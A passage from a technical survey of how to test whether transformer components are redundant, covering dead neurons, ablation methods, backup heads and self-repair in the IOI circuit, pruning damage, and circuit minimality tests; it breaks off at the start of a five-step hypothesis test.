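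The relative output norm also gave more consistent results across benchmarks than first-token attention. With first-token attention, the threshold that flagged 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was 0.08 on MMLU and 0.27 on PIQA. The flagged heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. With the relative output norm, the thresholds were 0.46 and 0.44, and the share of flagged heads in each layer barely changed between the two benchmarks.

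The researchers measured a head's output before multiplying it by $W_O$. This seems risky because rescaling $W_V$ and $W_O$ in opposite directions changes the score but not what the head does. However, the choice made little difference in the three models tested, where they could zero an average of 8.6% of heads using this measure and 8.3% using the length of the vector after $W_O$.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose a new set of heads on every forward pass, so the 12% figure is the average share of heads that a model can do without on one question. This doesn't mean that one can permanently delete 12% of the heads. Suppose a model has 100 heads and each is inactive on a different 12% of the questions. One could then zero 12 heads on an average question, but permanently deleting any one of them would damage the answers to other questions. The method also doesn't save computation, because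 one has to compute a head's output before measuring its norm.

Accuracy is also a loose standard. A drop of one percentage point on MMLU is a net loss of about 140 correct answers, and many more answers could change if some wrong ones became right. Accuracy doesn't measure changes in confidence that leave the chosen answer the same, so the test would miss a component like GPT-2's entropy neurons.

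### Neurons that never fire

Inactivity is easy to define for ReLU neurons because an inactive one outputs exactly zero. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that were always inactive in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, court opinions, parliamentary debates and other text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were "dead", meaning they never fired on any of this text.

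The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them. The 350-million-parameter model had none, possibly because it applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP layer, while the other OPT models apply it before.

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. This is plausible because other neurons in the same layers respond only to very specific inputs. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons each detect one to five particular tokens, such as the different spellings of "weather", and would look dead in a sample without those tokens. Some neurons fire only at the first few positions of a text, so they would look dead in a sample that omitted the beginnings of documents.

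The OPT result does not hold for most later models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) counts dead neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models, using five datasets of questions, reviews and comments. The table gives the results at 16-bit precision.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
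| Phi-2 | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Only OPT uses ReLU. The activation functions of the other models rarely output exactly zero, so Singh and Sajjad counted a neuron in those models as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. The percentages for OPT and the other models therefore measure slightly different things.

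A fixed threshold is also harder to interpret in current models. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common MLP design in language models is now SwiGLU, used in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. Each SwiGLU neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x = -5$, the SiLU factor is about −0.03, which is within the threshold. But if $w_{\text{up}} \cdot x = 30$, the neuron's output is about −1. A check on a SwiGLU neuron should therefore record the product of the SiLU factor and $w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$, and preferably multiply it by the norm of the outgoing weights.

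Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) report in *Aurora* that neurons can still die in models trained with Muon, an increasingly popular optimizer. Muon's updates to the matrices that feed an MLP layer can be much smaller for some neurons than for others. A neuron with persistently small updates learns slowly, which can keep its later updates small, until it no longer contributes to the output. The researchers also found dead neurons in published models, especially in the early layers. They define a dead neuron by its small gradients and updates during training, so their results are not directly comparable with counts of activations. They present the problem as a reason to use their own optimizer.

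### What a million silent tokens prove

Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens. The chance that it stays silent on $n$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with silence at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A neuron that never fired on a million independent tokens may therefore still fire on up to 3,000 tokens in a billion. Voita and colleagues used 20 million tokens, which would lower the limit to 150 in a billion if the tokens were independent.

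The limit applies to one neuron chosen in advance, but researchers usually test thousands and pick out the silent ones. If 10,000 neurons each fired on 3 tokens per million, about 500 of them would stay silent on a sample of a million tokens. For 95% confidence that the limits hold for all 10,000 neurons together, the 3 in the formula has to increase to about 12.

Tokens from the same document are not independent, which weakens the bound further. Suppose a neuron fires on every token of Welsh text and nowhere else, and the sample has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If none of them is in Welsh, the neuron is silent on all million tokens, but the sample contains only 1,000 independent observations. Up to 3 in 1,000 documents could still be in Welsh, so the neuron could fire on 3,000 tokens per million, a thousand times the bound for independent tokens. Sampling a few tokens from each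 of many documents gives a stronger test than reading a few documents in full.

The bound also holds only for the kind of text in the sample, so a billion tokens of Wikipedia would not show whether a component is inactive on code.

People who train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features, have the same difficulty. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that counting within a single batch of text often marks rare features as dead. The paper therefore counts over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens and records how many features that did not fire in one window fire in the next. The same check would be useful for neurons, since any that fire on a second sample were not dead.

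We can occasionally prove from the weights that a neuron never fires, which a sample of text cannot establish. If we fold layer normalisation's learned scale and shift into the next layer's weights and biases, its output vector has length at most $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, the limit is 27.7. A ReLU neuron with an incoming weight norm of 0.1 and a bias of −3 then receives at most $27.7 \times 0.1 - 3 = -0.23$, so it cannot fire on any text. With a bias of −2, the maximum would be 0.77, so the neuron might fire, but real text may never produce a vector that points in the necessary direction.

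### When a single weight matters

One can also try to describe the inputs on which a component matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for single weights in MLP layers in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They mainly studied sparse transformers, in which training forces about 98 or 99% of the weights to be exactly zero. The zero weights are exactly redundant, so they tested only the remaining weights.

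For each weight, they ran the model with and without it and measured the KL divergence between the two predictions at every token. They gave a language model the tokens that accounted for 90% of the total divergence, along with up to eight tokens of context on each side. The language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each describing a condition such as "the current token is a digit".

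To score a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the description was true. The share of the damage that this repaired is the recovery. They also did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the description was false, and called the share repaired in this case the inverse. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse}).$$

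Suppose the model's loss is 2.0000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. If keeping the weight only where the description is true gives a loss of 2.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the description is false gives 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a score of at least 0.75 and rejected any description that was true of more than half the tokens. A description true of a random half of the tokens would score about 0.5.

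One weight in a model of Python code passed the test with 100% recovery. Its description was that the current token is "import" or "from". If that description is right, deleting the weight should have little effect on other tokens. The test only partly confirms this because it uses the average loss, where improvements on some tokens can cancel out damage on others.

A description can also fail because its vocabulary is too limited. For example, another weight reduces the probability of a closing quotation mark while the text is still inside a string. When descriptions could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing them to refer to the eight preceding tokens raised the best score to 0.83.

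The researchers selected each description on one sample of text and tested it on another. They then applied a stricter test on ten further samples, requiring the average score to pass the threshold and stand out clearly from noise. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
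| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of weights with a single short description as 12 to 31%, which matches no column of the results. The stricter figures, 15.0% and 9.6% for the sparse models, are the safest to use.

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture, but the gap between them partly reflects how much a single weight can affect the loss. In the sparse models, a sizeable number of weights raise the loss by at least 0.0001 when removed, and about a quarter of these passed the stricter test. The dense models have hardly any such weights, so their scores depend more on noise. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples,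 compared with 85 to 90% in the sparse models. A dense model may have equally simple conditions that apply to groups of weights, but this method would not find them.

The percentages also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the order of the tested models stayed the same.

Describing a neuron's incoming weights one at a time can give more detail than describing only its activation. One neuron in the code model fires mainly on numbers, and several of its nine nonzero incoming weights matter for numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. In the sparse model of stories, a neuron that fires on verbs of speech such as "whispered" has 86 nonzero incoming weights. Some of the 20 strongest raise its activation on those verbs, while others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed". The other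 66 had effects too small to measure individually, but removing them all together could still have a measurable effect.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their descriptions specify when a weight matters but not what it does. The functions also cannot easily express conditions that depend on meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so some weights with simple roles may have failed the test. The new text came from the same source as the original sample, and a description that holds on Python code may not hold on other text.

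## Removing a component and measuring the effect

Recorded activations show how much a component writes, but not whether the rest of the network depends on it. An ablation test checks this by comparing the network's results with and without the component's normal output. Researchers can also ablate parts of the weight matrices. They have to choose the replacement value, the metric, the inputs and the tolerance, which is the largest change that still counts as no effect. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

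### Choosing a replacement value

The later layers need some value to work with, so even "deleting" a component means replacing its output with zeros. The common options are:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen input.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched input that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.
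- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes what the component had computed about the input, which is the harm that the test should measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers, by making them treat the input as a different one or by giving them a combination of values that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they choose

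$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_A(X, a),\, M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the normal output on input $X$, $M_A(X, a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses, and none of those is below the loss of $a^*$.

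Suppose a component's output $a$ is 10, 10, 10 and 14 on four inputs, and the rest of the network computes $(a - 10)^2$, which gives 0, 0, 0 and 16.

| Replacement | Output after ablation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 9,264 |
| Value from a random input | 0 or 16 | 96 |
| Mean (11) | 1 | 57 |
| Optimal (12) | 4 | 48 |

With a tolerance of 60, the component is redundant under mean and optimal ablation but necessary under the other two. All four replacements delete the same information, so nearly all the damage from zero ablation comes from spoofing.

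The differences are also large in real networks. Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 88.9% as much as counterfactual ablation. Optimal and counterfactual ablation also ranked components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero and counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation requires a suitable matched input for every test input, which is hard to construct for most text. Optimal ablation doesn't need matched inputs, but it requires searching for a constant by gradient descent, which may not find the best one.

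The result of mean ablation also depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. If they had averaged over the test sentences, in which one name always occurs twice, the average would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated, and the heads that detect the repetition might have looked unnecessary.

### Choosing a metric, inputs and a tolerance

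In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model completes a sentence such as one about Mary and John that breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct name is the indirect object, Mary. Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

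A logit difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. If an ablation lowers it to 1, the right name is still 2.7 times as probable. A researcher who records only which name the model prefers will find no effect, while one who tolerates at most a 10% drop in the logit difference will call the component necessary. The logit difference also doesn't detect the removal of a component that raises both names' logits equally, even though the model may need that component to predict a name at all.

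One can compare the ablated model's outputs with the correct answers or, as Li and Janson do, with the original model's outputs. The second comparison also detects changes that cancel out in the accuracy.

The choice of inputs affects ablation results, just as it affects recorded activations. The Llama 2 head that was dormant on Wikipedia but active on code would appear redundant in an ablation test that used only Wikipedia text.

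### The IOI circuit and its backup heads

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each token which token came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
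| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to the remaining name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the right name's logit when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences separated the two signals. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. The model therefore relies more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself.

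Wang and colleagues found the name movers with path patching. It replaces a head's output with its value on a three-name sentence, but only along the paths that reach the logits without passing through another head. This measures the head's direct effect. Three heads strongly supported the right name, and two opposed it. They speculate that the opposing heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong.

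They then ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, other heads were supporting the right name. They labelled eight of these as backups. Four behaved much like name movers, and the other four had more varied attention patterns. One of the negative heads had also switched to supporting the right name.

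The name movers have the largest positive direct effect of any heads in the intact model, but the 5% drop alone could suggest that they are nearly redundant. A small effect after ablation shows that the network can manage without a component, but the network may still use that component when it is present.

### How much the network repairs itself

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. For every attention and MLP layer, they computed the layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely next token. They then ablated the layer by resampling and measured how far that logit fell once the later layers had responded. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, although one would expect it to fall by at least as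 much, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would then lower the logit by only 0.6. Sometimes a later attention layer compensated by contributing more, as layer 20 did after the ablation of layer 18. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top token's logit, also compensated by reducing it less when the ablation had already lowered it. The MLP layers' share of the compensation grew with the depth of the ablated layer, and they accounted for almost all of it at layer 23.

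Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing values. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can cope with the damage.

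The experiment covered whole layers and one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended it to single heads and ordinary training text in several model families, using a million tokens for many of the models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

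Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was substantial on many tokens but did not clearly correlate with the effect of ablation. Scaling up every ablation result by a fixed factor therefore cannot correct for self-repair.

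Part of the repair requires no other component to change its output. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel, Rushing and Nanda derive

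$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$ instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. However, normalisation also scales up the logits of other tokens. A competing token that the head doesn't affect goes from 12 to 12.24, so the gap between the two tokens shrinks from 3 to 2.55. Measured by this gap, normalisation offsets only a tenth of the loss.

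Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. The type of ablation affects this share. They examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer could even raise the logit of the correct token, although the head had been supporting that token. They also trace part of the repair to a few MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote, though the neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

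More recent work suggests that some of this is ordinary behaviour rather than a reaction to damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reverses the one before. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in training but had appeared by a fifth of the way through.

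If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length with a similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Patrawala and colleagues found by intervention that a layer adjusts this cancellation to the strength of the previous layer's output. Ablating the first layer would therefore also remove the cancellation, and the measured loss would be only 80% as large as expected. This can't explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit, because that circuit is in GPT-2, one of the two model families without this pattern.

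### Why single removals do not add up

Two small networks, based on examples by McGrath and colleagues, show how removing a single component can mislead. In the first, a main component adds 2 to the output, and a backup adds 2 only if the main component is missing. In the second, one component (the writer) adds 2, and another (the eraser) subtracts whatever the writer added.

| Network | Intact output | First part removed | Second part removed | Both removed |
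|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main component and backup | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Writer and eraser | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the network with a backup, removing components one at a time changes nothing, but removing them together causes a change of 2. In the network with an eraser, the changes from removing components one at a time add up to 2, but removing them together changes nothing. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that common definitions of a faithful explanation assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. Both networks violate this assumption.

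The IOI circuit has interactions of this kind. To check that every head in the circuit is needed, Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and then most of the backups, one after another, with all heads outside the circuit already ablated. Each row of the table adds one removal to those above it. (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.)

| Head removed | Role | Logit difference afterwards |
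|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.62 |
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.26 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 1.91 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 2.11 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 1.88 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 1.65 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 1.49 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 1.37 |
| L11H2 | Backup | 0.95 |
| L9H7 | Backup | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues' main results give the intact circuit a score of about 3.10, so the starting value is uncertain, but the later steps do not depend on it. Removing L9H6 raised the score by 0.20, even though this head directly supports the right name in the full model. Removing the backup head L11H2 near the end lowered the score by 0.42, more than removing any of the three name movers did at the start. Each effect depends on which heads had already been removed, so a different order would probably give different numbers.

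The MLP layers in GPT-2 small, which could be removed one at a time but not all together, raise a similar problem. Ablating all eleven after the first lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, an average drop of 0.42 per layer, or 12% of the original score. With a tolerance of 15%, each layer could therefore pass a test for removal even without any self-repair.

If one plans to leave out several components, one should therefore remove them all at once. Finding which groups matter is harder, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. Grouping heads by role leaves fewer groups to test, but it can miss important combinations. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and compared the scores. The scores stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or by role. A greedy search that built up sets one head at a time found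 sets with mixed roles for which the scores differed by as much as 3.09.

### From pruning heads to gating them

Researchers were removing attention heads in groups before they studied circuits. In 2019, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig) and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Elena Voita and colleagues) both found that transformers could lose many of their heads with little effect on overall performance. Michel and colleagues scored the heads in a trained model and removed them. Voita and colleagues attached a learned switch to each head and penalised the model for leaving switches on. The rest of the network could adapt during this training, so their method tests whether a network can do without a head after adjusting, which is an easier test to pass than ablation with fixed weights.

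Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, note that most research on head pruning used small custom-trained transformers or BERT-style models. Their method works on modern language models and leaves the weights unchanged. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trains all the gates together to predict the next token of the task's answers.

A head that doesn't matter gives the training no reason to move its gate, so a gate near 1 could mean that the head is important or merely that nothing pushed the gate down. Nam and colleagues therefore continue the training twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. If the resulting gates are $G^+$ and $G^-$, the scores are

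$$\text{facilitating} = G^-, \quad \text{interfering} = 1 - G^+, \quad \text{irrelevant} = G^+(1 - G^-).$$

If a head helps, its gate stays open under both pressures, and if it hinders, its gate stays closed. When $G^+ = 0.9$ and $G^- = 0.1$, the gate follows the pressure, so the head scores 0.81 for irrelevance and 0.1 for each of the other roles.

The researchers fitted gates to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each task. In the table, a head counts as having a role if its score is at least 0.5. The last two columns give the range across the four models.

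| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

In a single run on syntax, nearly two thirds of the heads would appear unnecessary, but hardly any head was necessary in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task. Many heads can therefore substitute for one another, so a head is "irrelevant" only in combination with the other gates from that run. Some of the variation may also come from noise in the fitting. A closed gate is a zero ablation, so a head may score as facilitating only because later layers rely on its average output.

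Gates can also separate two abilities. The researchers trained one set of gates to preserve a model's performance when the prompt gave examples of a task and destroy it when the prompt gave an instruction. On a held-out task, forming plurals, the gates reduced accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The separation was less clean on some other tasks.

### What an average score hides

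Overall accuracy can hide a large loss on a small share of inputs. If a head matters on only 1% of inputs, and removing it lowers accuracy on those inputs from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, a drop most pruning studies would accept. Hooker and colleagues (2019) raised this problem for rare inputs and Yin and colleagues (2023) for difficult ones. Studies can address it by reporting results separately for the inputs on which a component is most likely to matter. Rushing and Nanda, for example, measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

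A pruned model can also score well on general text even when a particular ability has been damaged. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways and examined what happened inside the IOI circuit. They zeroed the weights of 30, 50 or 70% of either the heads or the MLP neurons, chosen by smallest norm or at random, and did not retrain the model. They measured perplexity on a set of simple stories. The table shows six of the thirteen models, including the original.

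| Parts removed | Logit difference | Right name preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, smallest norm | 0.20 | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| 50% of heads, smallest norm | −0.20 | 45.7% | 41.2 |
| 30% of heads, random | −0.71 | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, smallest norm | −2.48 | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, random | −0.90 | 35.6% | 102.1 |

Removing half the heads by norm eliminated the name movers, and the model chose between the names almost at random. Removing 30% of the neurons by norm left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place, but the name movers' combined direct contribution to the logit difference went from +3.58 to −1.10. One of them, L9H6, gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. It could still copy a name, but the damaged residual stream directed it to the wrong one. Checking only that the circuit's heads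 were still present would not have revealed the reversal.

This model had lower perplexity than the one with 30% of its heads removed at random, but it did far worse on IOI. Its perplexity still rose from 11.5 to 74.6, which is a sign of damage. Its accuracy on the task shows the failure more clearly, falling from 94.8% to 17.7%. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call that loss of accuracy modest, which does not fit the figures.

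Their explanation of the reversal has a problem too. They argue that pruning by norm removed the largest neurons, which supply the information the heads need, but their procedure removes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. If the procedure is as they describe it, the result is further evidence that a small norm doesn't make a neuron expendable. However, the comparison with random pruning is confounded, because the random method removed the same share of neurons from every layer, while the norm-based method ranked all neurons together and could take many more from some layers than from others. Setting thousands of neurons to zero also removes their average outputs, so some of the damage may be spoofing.

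The damage also depended on the task. In a second test, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, a task that relies mainly on MLP layers. Removing 30% of the heads by norm lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 66.1%, while removing 30% of the neurons by norm lowered it to 0.2%.

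## Testing whether a circuit is minimal

A circuit found by ablation tests still needs to be checked for unnecessary components. If the tester removes only one component at a time, components that can substitute for each other will all look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the tester to remove other components before the one being tested.

### Removing the substitutes first

Let $F(C)$ be the average score of a circuit $C$ on the task, with everything outside $C$ ablated, and let $M$ be the full network. Wang and colleagues call $C$ minimal if, for every component $v$ in it, there is a set $K$ of other components in $C$ for which

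$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. The backslash means "without", so the formula gives the effect of removing $v$ from a circuit that has already lost $K$.

The clipped version of the four-unit network, which returns $\min(y, 1)$, shows why $K$ is necessary. At $x = 2$, removing either twin alone, $h_1$ or $h_2$, doesn't change the output. But if we remove $K = \{h_2\}$ first, removing $h_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so $h_1$ passes the test. Likewise, $h_2$ passes with $K = \{h_1\}$. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero, such as $h_4$, fails whatever $K$ we choose.

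Completeness pulls the other way. It requires that

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so the circuit and the full network must respond alike to the same damage. At $x = 2$, the circuit $\{h_1\}$ gives the right output and is minimal. But if we remove $h_1$ from both, the circuit returns 0 while the network still returns 1, because it has $h_2$. Only $\{h_1, h_2\}$ is both minimal and complete.

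A minimal circuit in this sense therefore has no irrelevant components, but it may not be the smallest possible circuit. The circuit $\{h_1\}$ gives the shortest account of how the network can produce its output, but predicting what the network does after damage requires both units.

### What the tests found in the IOI circuit

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit score 0.46 less than the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. To test minimality, Wang and colleagues chose a set $K$ for each head, usually from the rest of its group. The table shows six of the 26 results.

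| Head | Role | Removed first | Score before and after removing the head | Change as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5 | Induction | The other three induction heads | 2.12 → 0.97 | 32% |
| L4H11 | Previous token | The other previous-token head | 2.28 → 1.31 | 27% |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | The other negative name mover | 3.13 → 4.07 | 26% |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 → 0.24 | 22% |
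| L5H8 | Induction | Both negative name movers | 4.07 → 3.83 | 7% |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | The name movers and negative heads | 0.45 → 0.41 | 1% |

Wang and colleagues found that every head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value for some $K$, and concluded that none was irrelevant. The evidence is convincing for L5H5 but weak for L9H0, which changed the score by only 0.04. A head passes if any one of its $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) possible sets $K$ meets the threshold. With such a low threshold, anyone who tried enough sets would probably find one that worked by chance.

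A proof of completeness, by contrast, has to cover all 67 million subsets of the circuit. One large gap is enough to disprove completeness, and Wang and colleagues' greedy search found the gap of 3.09 mentioned earlier. One of the greedy sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and it is hard to tell from this mixture what the circuit is missing.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and two of the induction heads, among others. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, yet its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the simpler circuit. But when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model performed much better. When they used the greedy search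 to choose which heads to remove, the gap from the model was similarly large for both circuits.

### Circuits that pass for the wrong reason

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* (Niels and Iván, winter 2023–24) gives small examples in which these definitions produce strange results. In one, node $A$ performs the task perfectly by itself, and the network adds its output to those of two other nodes, which always output −1 and +1. These constants cancel, so removing only one of them makes the sum wrong.

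| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{A, -1, +1\}$ | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $\{A\}$ | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $\{A, +1\}$ | 0 | No | No | Yes |

The three-node circuit counts as minimal because removing any single node ruins the score, but removing both constants together does not lower it. Niels and Iván conclude that a minimality test should consider every subset of components, not just each component on its own.

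Whether a circuit counts as minimal also depends on how we divide the network into nodes. If we treat the two constants as one node, removing that node changes nothing, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. Splitting the node in two makes the circuit minimal again. The finer division hides unnecessary parts here, although one would expect it to reveal more of them.

The circuit $\{A, +1\}$ is a problem for completeness because it counts as incomplete, even though removing a node fixes it. The definition includes the case where $K$ is empty, in which completeness is the same as faithfulness. Any unfaithful circuit is therefore incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra component.

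Niels and Iván also point out that a complete circuit must include every backup head. They think this requirement is debatable. An account of normal behavior could leave out the backup heads, but an account that has to predict the effects of ablation would need to include them.

### Comparing edges with random ones

Wang and colleagues did not specify how large an effect must be to count. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this by comparing each part of a circuit with parts that are probably irrelevant. They tested edges, the connections that carry the output of one head or MLP layer to another, and usually removed them by counterfactual ablation.

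The test has five steps:

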